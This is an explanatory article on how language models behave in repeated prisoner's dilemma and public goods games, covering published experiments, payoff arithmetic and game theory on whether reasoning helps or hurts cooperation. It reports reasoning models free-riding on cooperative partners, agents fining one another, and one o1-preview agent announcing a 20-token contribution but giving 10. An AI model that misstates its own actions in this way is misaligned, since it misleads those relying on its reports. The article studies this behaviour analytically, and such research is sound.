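# Cooperation and collective welfare in repeated games among reasoning agents

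## Repeated social dilemmas and how collective welfare is measured

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all are better off if all cooperate. Fishing crews that share a lake face one, as do software agents that share an overloaded online service. Economists and biologists study these dilemmas through simple games with stated payoffs, and computer scientists now have language models play the same games. When the same players meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the others did earlier, which can give even a selfish player a reason to cooperate. Researchers disagree on whether better reasoning helps players cooperate or helps them exploit one another.

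The disagreement sharpened in 2025, when Li and Shirado reported in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* that groups of language models with explicit reasoning cooperated less and gained less than groups without it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found much the same in a game whose players could also punish and reward one another. Game theory gives reason to expect the opposite, since a player who looks ahead can see that defecting now may lead others to stop cooperating later. Li and Shirado themselves cite learning algorithms that avoided the short-sighted choice. The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it arises because studies measure "cooperation", "welfare" and "reasoning" differently.

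### The two basic games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives a player's own payoff.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Player defects | 3 | 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* lists the usual names for these payoffs: 3 is the temptation, 2 the reward, 1 the punishment and 0 the sucker's payoff. Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. If both players defect, they get 1 each, but if both cooperate, they get 2 each. Each cooperative choice lowers the chooser's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, so it adds 1 to the pair's total.

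Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game when the players meet once. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. If both players defect, a player who switches to cooperation lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because a player who switches to defection raises its payoff from 2 to 3.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each of N players receives an endowment e and contributes some part c of it to a common pool. The pool grows by a factor α, and all players share it equally, whatever they put in:

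payoff = e − c + α × (sum of all contributions) / N

The factor α lies between 1 and N, so each unit contributed increases the group's total payoff but returns less than one unit to the contributor. Li and Shirado used groups of four and doubled the contributions, so N = 4 and α = 2. If each player has an endowment of 1 and either keeps it or contributes all of it, a round has five possible outcomes, one for each number of contributors from zero to four.

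| Contributors | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | – | 8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 |

If all contribute, each earns 2. If one player defects instead, it keeps its own unit and still receives 1.5 from the pool, for a total of 2.5, while the other three earn 1.5 each. Free-riding means taking a share of what others contribute while contributing little or nothing, and here it always earns a player half a unit more than contributing. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, therefore, nobody contributes and each player earns 1.

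The temptation to free-ride depends on the number of players and the multiplication factor. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used seven players and a factor of 1.6. If all seven share one pool, a contributor recovers about 0.23 of each token it gives, compared with 0.5 in Li and Shirado's game. A cooperation rate of 50 percent therefore represents a larger sacrifice in the seven-player game.

### What repetition adds

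In a repeated game, the same players play the same game several times. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a player can then use its current move to reward or punish other players' earlier moves. A one-shot game has no later round in which to do this. The prisoner's dilemma was played repeatedly from the start. In 1950 its inventors, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row.

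Conditional cooperation means cooperating as long as others do. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation and then repeats the partner's last move. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects earns 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, while a player who always cooperates earns 2 in every round. Their totals are equal after two rounds, and the defector's total is lower from the third round on.

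Cooperation in a repeated game depends on how the game ends as well as how long it lasts. Experimenters often fix a continuation probability, δ, the chance that another round follows the current one. With δ = 0.75, a game lasts four rounds on average, and no player knows which round is the last. If δ is high enough, cooperation can be an equilibrium. When players know which round is the last, a selfish player defects in it because nobody can retaliate afterward. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) told models playing the prisoner's dilemma that there would be ten rounds. Li and Shirado gave no number of rounds and wrote only that future interactions were uncertain, so each model had to guess how likely they were. A low cooperation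 rate under those instructions could come from a pessimistic guess as well as from selfishness.

### Where the cooperation rate and welfare part

The cooperation rate is the share of choices that are cooperative. Where players can contribute any amount, researchers report the average contribution or classify players using cut-offs. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call an agent a high contributor if it gives at least 15 of its 20 tokens and a free-rider if it gives 5 or fewer, so an agent that gives 10 tokens every round is neither.

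Collective welfare is the sum of all players' payoffs. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add up every player's payoff over every round and rescale the total so that 0 is the lowest sum the game allows and 1 the highest. The choice of baseline can change how large a difference looks. Li and Shirado report average earnings of 3,932 points for groups of the non-reasoning model GPT-4o and 740 for groups of the reasoning model o1, a ratio of more than five to one. Those figures appear to count only what a group gained above its endowments, since ten rounds of full contribution would add 4,000 points to the 4,000 that four players receive anyway. With the endowments included, the o1 groups ended with about 60 percent of what the GPT-4o groups had. Both comparisons are correct, but the first shows how much of the possible gain a group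 captured, while the second shows how much it had at the end.

A sum also doesn't show how payoffs are divided among the players. In the public goods table, the total rises from 4 to 5 when a single player contributes, although that player's own payoff falls from 1 to 0.5. The sum also leaves out anyone outside the game. Affonso cites work in which pricing algorithms learned to collude. Sellers who keep prices high together are cooperating, and their joint profit rises, but their customers pay more.

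In both basic games, each additional cooperative choice adds the same amount to the total, so the cooperation rate and welfare move together. Costly punishment breaks that link because one player pays to make another lose, and both losses reduce the total. *Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) reported an experiment in which 104 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a continuation probability of 0.75. Cooperating meant paying 1 unit to give the partner 2 units in one version and 3 in another, and defecting meant taking 1 unit from the partner. Some participants could also pay 1 unit to make the partner lose 4. This option raised cooperation from 21.2 to 52.4 percent of decisions in the first version and from 43.0 to 59.7 percent in the second, but average payoffs did not change significantly.

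In the first version, each cooperative choice creates a net 1 unit, each defection creates none, and each punishment destroys 5. Punishments made up only 7.6 percent of decisions, but they destroyed an average of 0.38 units per decision, more than the 0.31 units that the extra cooperation added. In the second version, cooperation creates 2 units and punishment was rarer, at 5.8 percent of decisions, so the gain and the loss nearly cancelled.

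Longer play may reverse the loss in earnings from punishment. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2024) found that contributions rose over 40 rounds when players could fine one another. Engelmann and Nikiforakis describe an experiment in which punishment raised both cooperation and group earnings in fixed groups over 50 rounds, and the need to punish tends to shrink as cooperation grows. But these gains depend on accurate information and on whom people punish. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) found that ordinary punishment lowered net payoffs even in the long run when players observed contributions imperfectly. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran public goods experiments with 16 groups of participants around the world, and in some of them people punished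 high contributors heavily enough to cancel the gain in cooperation.

Language models can also contribute more while earning less. In the game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues built, one token spent on punishment removes three from the target, so the group loses four in total, whereas a token spent on reward goes to another player, which leaves the group's total unchanged. OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings but earned less. In the single run at the highest setting, it averaged 36.95 tokens a round, below the 40 it would have earned if every player had free-ridden.

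In threshold games, more cooperation can lower group welfare even without punishment. In Willis and colleagues' version, everyone receives a benefit of 2 if at least half the players cooperate, and each player who does not cooperate keeps 1 unit. For four players, the group total is 4 if nobody cooperates, 3 if one does, 10 if two do, 9 if three do and 8 if all do. A lone cooperator gives up a unit without producing the benefit, and the third and fourth cooperators give up theirs when the group already has it. Universal cooperation scores 0.71 on the rescaled measure.

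Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, add risk. Six players start with 40 units each and may put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys all remaining savings with probability p. A group that meets the target exactly keeps 120 units, while a group whose members all contribute the maximum in every round also meets it but keeps nothing. At p = 0.9, a group that stops at 118 can expect to keep 12.2 units, about half of the 24 it could expect if it contributed nothing. When p is below one half, the best joint policy is to contribute nothing. At p = 0.3, for example, this leaves an expected 168 units, compared with 120 for a group that meets the target exactly.

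Players in a threshold game face partly a coordination problem, since those who want to cooperate must still settle on how much each will give. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) describes threshold games in these terms and finds that information about what others are doing helps a group gather the needed contributions but also spreads free-riding. A high cooperation rate in a threshold game may therefore indicate poor coordination.

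### Four meanings of "greater reasoning"

A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it answers questions by producing text piece by piece. The simplest way to make it reason more is to have it deliberate longer before it answers. Li and Shirado instructed GPT-4o to write out a set number of steps before choosing and, in another test, to reconsider its first answer. The model stayed the same, so any change in its choices came from the instruction and the added text.

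A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts so that highly rewarded responses become more likely. The training problems are often in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the result. In Li and Shirado's games, the reasoning model o1 took an average of 25.89 seconds per decision, compared with 1.85 for GPT-4o. But the two models may differ in other ways. Li and Shirado assume that the models they pair share the same foundations because their release dates are close. Only their comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off uses the same model in both conditions.

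Greater general capability is broader still, covering everything that makes one model better than another across many tasks. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers and scored strategic depth, or how many steps of "what will they expect me to do" a model works through, separately from cooperation. Depth scores were fairly close, from 0.54 to 0.90, while cooperation ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent. The developer explained more of the spread in cooperation than model size or reasoning capability did. Capability also affects whether a willing agent succeeds. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) looks at joint work in which agents lose nothing by helping. In that study, GPT-4.1-mini almost never withheld help deliberately but still did badly because it lacked the competence. Judged by group results alone, its performance would have been counted as a failure to cooperate.

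Better modelling of other agents means predicting what they will do and how they will respond to one's own moves. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that reasoning models gave more weight to a partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. However, models do not always act on what they understand. Several of the models that Huynh and colleagues tested could say which of two plans yielded more at a given level of risk, but contributed about the same amount regardless. When a player does act on its understanding, the effect on the group depends on the partner. A player who recognises tit-for-tat does best over a long game by cooperating, which gives the pair 4 points a round. A player who recognises that its partner always cooperates does best by defecting every time, which gives it 3 points a round and its partner 0, so the pair earns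 one point less than if both had cooperated.

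## The case that more reasoning lowers collective welfare

The argument against reasoning starts from the fact that a player in a public goods game earns more in any single round by free-riding. If a language model cooperates mainly because its training made cooperation the usual answer, then a model that works out the payoffs will find that cooperating lowers its own, and it will start to free-ride. Its partners will see this and stop contributing too, and the whole group will earn less. Li and Shirado looked for this pattern in single decisions and in groups that mixed a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their players a way to punish free-riders, and several reasoning models chose to avoid it.

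### More deliberation by the same model

Li and Shirado first tested GPT-4o in one round of the four-player public goods game. The model had 100 points and chose between Option A, contributing all of them, and Option B, keeping them. Before choosing, it had to list a set number of reasoning steps, and the researchers asked again whenever the list had the wrong number. They ran 100 trials for each number of steps.

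GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of trials with one reasoning step, which served as the baseline without reasoning. The rate fell by roughly 60 percent with five or six steps and only slightly further, to 33 percent, with 15. In a separate test, GPT-4o was told to reflect on its first answer, consider the outcomes and answer again. Its cooperation rate fell by 57.7 percent, to about 40 percent.

The added instruction must have caused the fall, but it is harder to tell which part of it was responsible. In one five-step answer, GPT-4o clarified the objective, went through the results of cooperating and of defecting, compared them, and finished with a step on uncertainty and maximising self-interest. The prompt had not told it to maximise its own points, and GPT-4o added that goal while filling in the steps. The extra steps may therefore have changed the model's goal as well as how carefully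 it calculated.

The reflection test has a different weakness. Asking a model to think again suggests that its first answer was wrong. When that answer is almost always to contribute, any tendency to switch will look like a loss of cooperation. A model that usually defects would have been a useful comparison, but Li and Shirado ran this test only on GPT-4o.

### Five pairs of models

They then compared five non-reasoning models with reasoning counterparts from the same developers, again running 100 trials per model in each game. Three of the six games measured cooperation. In the dictator game, a player divides 100 points with a partner who has none and cannot respond. The prisoner's dilemma used the payoffs from the table in the previous section, multiplied by 100, and the public goods game was the one described above. The results table gives each result without reasoning first, then with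 it.

| Models compared | Points given in dictator game | Cooperative choices in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperative choices in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50, 42 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, Flash-Thinking | 47, 30 | 96, 3 | 100, 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 49, 28 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41, 32 | 100, 96 | 99, 93 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off and on | 50, 10 | 100, 0 | 64, 0 |

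Cooperation falls in all fifteen comparisons, and only DeepSeek's drop from 3 to 0 is not significant at the 5 percent level. The drops vary greatly in size. The last two rows matter most because each compares a model with itself, though the Qwen pair appears only in the published version of the paper, not in the earlier preprint. Turning on extended thinking eliminated Qwen's cooperation but reduced Claude's by only six contributions in a hundred. If longer reasoning led to defection by itself, Claude's cooperation should have fallen much further. Later experiments, covered in a separate section, test how much of the difference comes from training.

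DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas without explicit reasoning, so reasoning could hardly reduce its cooperation further. Newer models may be more like DeepSeek-V3 than GPT-4o. *Benchmarking Cooperation-Sustaining Mechanisms and LLM Agents in Social Dilemmas* (Tewolde, Zhang et al.) reports that recent models consistently defect in single-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning.

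"Greed" is also a doubtful name for what most of these reasoning models do. A purely selfish player gives nothing in the dictator game, since giving can bring no return. But o1 gave away 42 points on average and kept everything in only 16 percent of trials, while it contributed in just 20 of 100 public goods games. DeepSeek-R1 gave 28 points and never cooperated in the other two games. The dictator knows exactly what its gift will do, whereas a contributor may find that everyone else has kept their points, so some of the defection may come from distrust of the partners rather than indifference to them. The order of the options may also have played a part, since the cooperative choice was always Option A. Li and Shirado acknowledge that models can favour an option for its position and leave randomising the order to later work. Option order can't explain the whole pattern, because the dictator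 game has no lettered options and giving fell there too.

The other three games measured whether a model would give up points to punish unfair behaviour. In the ultimatum game, it named the lowest offer it would accept, knowing that a rejection would leave both players with nothing. In the other two, it could spend 6 points to take 30 from a player who had failed to return a gift, or who had taken points from a third party. GPT-4o punished on behalf of the third party in 98 of 100 trials, and o1 did so in 59. Reasoning also reduced punishment in the Gemini and Qwen pairs. The reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished an ungenerous partner less often, but they demanded higher offers in the ultimatum game and punished slightly more often for the third party. The paper's abstract describes a consistent reduction in both cooperation and norm enforcement, but only the reduction in cooperation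 appears in all five pairs.

### What the players knew about the future

Each prompt ended with a statement that everything else, including preferable strategies, trust and future interaction, was uncertain. Li and Shirado chose this wording to avoid the defection that can occur when players know which round is last. In the preprint, they add that the models may have learned from the research literature that cooperation is beneficial in repeated public goods games. A model told that the game is repeated might recite that lesson.

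The wording addresses both concerns, but the models had to guess whether anyone could respond to them. If o1 expected a response and still kept its points in 80 of 100 games, that would be a much more serious failure of reasoning than a pessimistic guess.

In the ten-round game, players learned after each round how many others had contributed and what they themselves had earned, and were told that they would play again with the same group. From the second round on, o1 could therefore take its partners' reactions into account, but it had not been told how many rounds remained. Groups of four o1 players still contributed only about 20 percent of the time throughout. This is stronger evidence of a problem than the single-round figure, but conditional cooperation could also explain it, since a conditional cooperator will defect when grouped with three players who mostly defect. A later section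 covers studies by other researchers who told models about the repetition in advance.

### How defection spread in mixed groups

For the ten-round game, Li and Shirado formed groups of four with every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1 and ran each mix 100 times. Each player received a fresh 100 points every round. Groups of only GPT-4o gained 3,932 points, groups of only o1 gained 740, and each additional o1 player lowered the total. The preprint and the published version give the same figures.

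In this game, the points gained are proportional to the cooperation rate. GPT-4o gained 3,932 of a possible 4,000 points because it contributed 98.3 percent of the time, while o1 gained 740 because it contributed 18.5 percent of the time. The welfare gap is real, but it follows from the cooperation gap and so isn't separate evidence.

Earnings are more informative when compared between players in the same group. All four players receive equal shares of the pool, so one that keeps its points finishes the round exactly 100 points ahead of one that contributes. GPT-4o began by contributing about 95 percent of the time and o1 about 20 percent, which put an o1 player about 75 points ahead of a GPT-4o partner, on average, in the opening round. As expected, o1 earned more than its partners, at least early on. GPT-4o then contributed less often, with a steeper drop when more of its partners were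 o1, while o1 contributed slightly more often than at the start. As the two rates drew closer, o1's lead had to shrink.

Free-riding also stops being profitable in absolute terms much sooner than one would expect from the free-rider's lead over its partners. Under the payoffs in the previous section, a free-rider does better than a member of a fully cooperative group only while all three partners keep contributing.

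GPT-4o was fairly clearly reacting to its partners. All-GPT-4o groups kept contributing over the same ten rounds, so the passage of time did not cause the decline. Players saw only choices and earnings, so they could not know which model they faced. o1 contributed somewhat more when playing with GPT-4o, so it was not defecting unconditionally. According to Li and Shirado, it also contributed more when its endowment was larger.

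In groups with two o1 and two GPT-4o players, the overall cooperation rate started at 57.5 percent and settled below 50. At the starting rate, a group gains 230 points a round out of a possible 400. At 50 percent it gains 200, so by the end the spread of defection had reduced the group's gain by at least 30 points a round. Most of the shortfall was there from the beginning, because the two o1 players rarely contributed. Over the ten rounds, then, o1 lowered welfare mainly by its own defection and less by changing how GPT-4o played. Only these two models played in mixed groups, and a reasoning model that contributes as often as Claude might have had little effect on its partners.

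### A game with a choice of institutions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted their game from an experiment with people. Seven agents, all running the same model, played for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that did not. Each agent then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pool, which was multiplied by 1.6.

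Every agent then received another 20 tokens. Members of the sanctioning group saw what the others had contributed and could spend these tokens on rewarding or punishing one another, while members of the sanction-free group kept theirs. If all seven agents share a pool and contribute everything, each earns 52 tokens in the round, compared with 40 if nobody contributes. An agent alone in its group faces no dilemma because it gets back 1.6 tokens for every token it contributes, as one o1-preview agent worked out in round 14.

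The agents could look back over the past five rounds, but the researchers reshuffled the agents' numbers every round. An agent could respond to the group's overall behaviour and punish a low contributor immediately, but it could not recognise that player in the next round. This rules out strategies aimed at a particular partner, such as tit-for-tat, and removes much of what makes repetition useful for sustaining cooperation.

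The top four models in the results below are the non-reasoning ones. The last column counts contributions of 5 tokens or fewer, which the researchers define as free-riding.

| Model | Average contribution | Payoff per round | Chose sanctioning group | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 46.83 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 41.40 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 45.71 | 98.5% | 0% |
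| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 48.07 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 36.95 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 41.47 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 43.71 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 43.49 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 39.83 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

Every non-reasoning model contributed more than every reasoning model. However, GPT-4o-mini, a non-reasoning model, earned less than both o1-preview and low-effort o3-mini, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues write that non-reasoning models consistently earned more.

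o1-mini fits the argument best. One of its agents joined the sanctioning group in round 1, explaining that sanctions could encourage higher contributions, and gave 10 tokens. Others punished it so heavily that its payoff for the round was about −10.7. It then moved to the sanction-free group and contributed nothing, explaining that nobody there could enforce cooperation and that the others had been giving around 10 tokens. By round 10 it was reporting that the others also gave little or nothing. On average, o1-mini earned slightly less than the 40 tokens an agent gets when everyone free-rides.

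Three of the reasoning models free-rode about as often as they chose the sanction-free group. In the single run of o3-mini at high effort, agents chose that group 31 times out of 105, and 31 of the 105 contributions counted as free-riding. For o1-preview the two counts were 55 and 54, and for o1-mini the shares were 72 and 69 percent. These totals do not prove that the same agents did both in the same rounds, but they suggest that these models contributed when others could punish them and stopped when nobody could. GPT-4o-mini chose the sanction-free group in about 41 percent of cases and never free-rode there. The reasoning models seem to have understood the incentives correctly and then often moved to the group where the incentive to contribute was weakest.

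The remaining reasoning models failed in other ways. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly settled on a fixed contribution. One medium-effort agent gave exactly 10 tokens in all 15 rounds and explained each time that everyone else was doing the same. Seven agents who give 10 tokens each earn 46 each, which captures half of the possible gain. Nobody exploits anybody, but no agent is willing to try a higher amount. Agents running o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini swung between cooperation and defection.

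To test whether the rules or the wording had produced these patterns, the researchers varied the multiplier, the price and strength of punishment, and the endowment, and rewrote the instructions as a story about a community project. They ran each variation once, on Llama and o1-mini only. Llama always contributed at least 85 percent of its endowment. Free-riding by o1-mini ranged from 46 percent with the story to 90 percent with a multiplier of 2.5. The 90 percent figure is odd, because a higher multiplier makes contributions more valuable to everyone, but a single run is weak evidence.

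The non-reasoning models in this experiment also reasoned in the ordinary sense. All models had to write a justification for each decision, and the prompt for choosing a group told them to reason deeply. GPT-4o did so and never free-rode, whereas a short list of reasoning steps had sharply reduced its cooperation in Li and Shirado's test. DeepSeek-V3 looked selfish in Li and Shirado's public goods games, where it contributed in only 23 of 100, but generous here, where it gave at least 15 of its 20 tokens in 77 percent of decisions. It's impossible to say which difference between the games mattered, because this one has sanctions, a visible history and a choice of any amount from 0 to 20.

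### Why o3-mini contributed more and earned less

Higher reasoning effort raised o3-mini's average contribution from 9.28 to 11.07 and then to 12.57 tokens, while its payoff fell from 43.71 to 41.47 and then to 36.95. Sanctions can account for this, and the rules of the game show by how much. A contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, a reward token leaves it unchanged, and a punishment token lowers it by 4. Averaged over all agents, this gives:

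payoff = 40 + 0.6 × contribution − 4 × punishment tokens sent

The payoff without punishment follows from the contributions alone, and the distance to the actual payoff is what punishment destroyed.

| o3-mini setting | Payoff without punishment | Actual payoff | Lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45.57 | 43.71 | 1.86 |
| Medium | 46.64 | 41.47 | 5.17 |
| High | 47.54 | 36.95 | 10.59 |

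From low to high effort, higher contributions added about 2 tokens to earnings per agent per round, but the loss to punishment grew by almost 9, so punishment explains more than the whole fall in earnings. The losses correspond to roughly half a punishment token per agent per round at low effort and more than two and a half at high effort. Some of this punishment may have raised contributions, but each punishment token would have had to bring in nearly 7 extra tokens of contributions to make up for the loss it caused.

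The same calculation explains why GPT-4o earned more than any other model even though Llama contributed far more. GPT-4o lost almost nothing to punishment, while Llama lost more than 4 tokens per agent per round.

With greater effort, o3-mini's agents contributed more but destroyed the proceeds by fining one another, so their welfare fell for a different reason than calculated free-riding. It is uncertain whether greater effort caused the extra punishment, because high effort had only one run, for budget reasons, and payoffs varied widely across the five medium-effort runs, with a standard deviation of 9.07. The researchers print one agent's justifications from a medium-effort run. Every agent in that run gave 10 tokens, and this one saw no reason to punish anyone, so the losses probably arose in other runs. The medium-effort figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the reported total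 of 643.80 over 15 rounds comes to 42.92 a round rather than 41.47. Payoffs fall as effort rises with either figure.

### The proposed mechanism, step by step

Taken together, the two papers suggest a chain of events:

1. The model works out that keeping its endowment pays more, whatever the others do.
2. It acts on this result and free-rides.
3. Partners who cooperate only as long as others do see this and withdraw.
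4. Contributions fall so far that even the free-rider earns less than it would in a cooperative group.

The evidence that models make the calculation comes from their written justifications. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort these by type. When deciding what to contribute, o1-mini cited Nash equilibrium or similar game-theoretic arguments in 35.9 percent of cases and the benefits of free-riding in 28.3 percent. For the models that cooperated increasingly over time, the figures were 3.6 and 0.1 percent, and 91.5 percent of their justifications mentioned fostering cooperation. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that contributes nothing will naturally give a reason that fits its choice, whether or not that reason produced it.

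The cooperative models also mentioned their own payoffs in 84.5 percent of these justifications. In one, Llama wrote that giving all 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings and, by extension, its own. Taken by itself, the claim about its own earnings is wrong, because a contributor in a pool of seven recovers only about 0.23 of each token. Llama also gave possible rewards from the others as a reason for a large contribution, and these could make up the difference. If models like Llama cooperate partly because of faulty arithmetic, models that calculate better would have one less reason to cooperate. Neither paper tested this directly, for instance by giving Llama the correct calculation and checking whether it still contributed.

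The models differ most in whether calculating leads them to free-ride. GPT-4o's falling cooperation shows that deliberation can lead to defection, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet deliberated and still contributed in 93 of 100 games. A model's choice depends on what it is trying to achieve as well as on knowing which action has the highest payoff. Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning techniques may carry over a habit from games like poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, but they did not test this explanation.

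The mixed groups of GPT-4o and o1 provide good evidence that partners withdraw, though from only one pair of models. The game with sanctions can't show whether one kind of model makes another cooperate less, because all seven agents ran the same model. Contributions by o1-mini did collapse over the rounds, but this could be because conditional cooperators gave up on one another or because each agent separately discovered that it earned more by contributing nothing. The final drop in earnings follows from the payoffs once enough players stop contributing, so it needs no further evidence.

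This chain of reasoning depends on the agent considering only the current round. One o1-preview agent came close to looking further ahead. It had earned 66 tokens in a round of mutual rewards. After cooperation declined, it argued for rejoining the sanctioning group and contributing all 20 tokens to encourage the others to do the same. In a later round, it again announced a contribution of 20 tokens but gave 10.

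## The case that better reasoners can sustain cooperation

A selfish player that considers its total earnings over the whole game can have good reason to cooperate, because if it defects, its partners may stop cooperating in every later round. Game theorists have worked out how likely those later rounds must be for this loss to outweigh the gain from defecting, and in the games described so far the required probability is modest. In other games, every further step of reasoning leaves all the players worse off. Whether reasoning supports cooperation or undermines it depends largely on what the players know about the end of the game and what they believe about one another.

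### How likely the next round must be

The calculation is easiest for grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until someone defects and then defecting for ever. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma use it. Let T stand for the temptation payoff of 3, R for the reward of 2 and P for the punishment of 1, and let δ be the continuation probability. A player that always cooperates can expect

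R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A player that defects now gets T once and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ and rearranging shows that cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 1/2

At δ = 0.75, a player can expect 8 points from cooperating and 6 from defecting. At δ = 0.4, the totals are 3.33 and 3.67, so defecting is better. Delaying defection doesn't help, because players face the same choice with the same expected future in every round they reach.

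The threat is also credible, because once one player defects in every round, the other can do no better than to defect too. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players would want to follow their strategies from every point in the game, including points they never expect to reach.

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold of one half. Below it, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round, and at exactly one half there are many others. The paper's δ measures how much a player values the next round's payoff compared with this round's, but the algebra is the same for a continuation probability.

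The public goods game works the same way. With an endowment of 1, each player earns α per round if all contribute. A player that keeps its unit while the others contribute earns 1 + α(N − 1)/N, and if nobody contributes from then on, it earns 1 in each later round. Putting these values in place of R, T and P gives

δ ≥ (N − α) / (α(N − 1))

The threshold is 2/6, or one third, for Li and Shirado's game, which has four players and a factor of 2. It is 5.4/9.6, or 0.5625, for the seven players and factor of 1.6 that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used, if all seven share a pool and nobody can punish. Games with these continuation probabilities last only 1.5 and 2.3 rounds on average. Adding players while α stays the same raises the threshold, but never above 1/α.

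These numbers make o1's behaviour in Li and Shirado's ten-round game harder to justify. A player that believed its three partners were using grim trigger should have kept its points only if it thought the chance of another round was below one third. Such pessimism would be odd, because the players knew that they would meet the same group again. But the calculation depends on the belief that the partners were using grim trigger, and o1 had no assurance that they were.

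Grim trigger in a group also requires everyone to stop contributing after a single defection. If the other three players in Li and Shirado's game kept contributing anyway, the free-rider would earn 2.5 units every round instead of 2, so players would have no selfish reason to contribute.

### What the folk theorem allows

Cooperation through grim trigger is one case of a more general result, the folk theorem. Any feasible combination of average payoffs can arise in an equilibrium if it gives every player more than they could secure whatever the others do, provided that the game has no known last round and δ is high enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can secure 1 by always defecting. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that the result still holds when threats must be credible, for any two-player game and, under a mild condition on the payoffs, for larger groups.

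Grim trigger has a weakness when the players reason well. After a defection, both would earn more by starting afresh than by punishing each other forever, and if they expect to start afresh, the threat no longer deters defection. Fudenberg and Maskin's proof instead uses punishments that last a set number of rounds. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, one round of mutual defection is too little, because a defector gains 1 point now and loses only 1 point later. Two rounds are enough if δ + δ² ≥ 1, which requires δ to be at least about 0.62, so this milder punishment needs a more certain future than grim trigger does.

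Tewolde and colleagues use a trigger strategy to prove that repetition can support the cooperative outcome in each of the four social dilemmas they gave to language models. They prove the same for mediators and contracts, which a later section covers. They also note that permanent defection remains an equilibrium. If the partner will defect whatever happens, a player that cooperates loses a point and gains nothing in return.

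The theorem also allows very unequal bargains. For example, one player might defect in every third round while the other always cooperates. The first player averages about 2.33 points a round and the second about 1.33. Both do better than under permanent defection, so a threat to defect forever can sustain the arrangement. Extortion strategies, which a later section describes, exploit this possibility.

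The folk theorem shows that selfish reasoning need not lead to defection, but it doesn't predict cooperation. A player that understands the theorem still has to work out which of the many equilibria its partners expect.

### Where each further step of reasoning costs money

If both players know that the game has exactly ten rounds, good reasoning leads them to defect in every round. Because both will defect in the last round, neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this argument backward induction. Each player ends with 10 points, although mutual cooperation would have given each 20.

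Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) note in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that the backward induction argument holds for any fixed number of rounds. A game that everyone knows will last a thousand rounds can't sustain cooperation between perfectly rational players, while a game with δ = 0.5, which lasts two rounds on average, can. But an uncertain length is not enough by itself, because if both players know that the game can't go beyond round 20, they can start the induction there.

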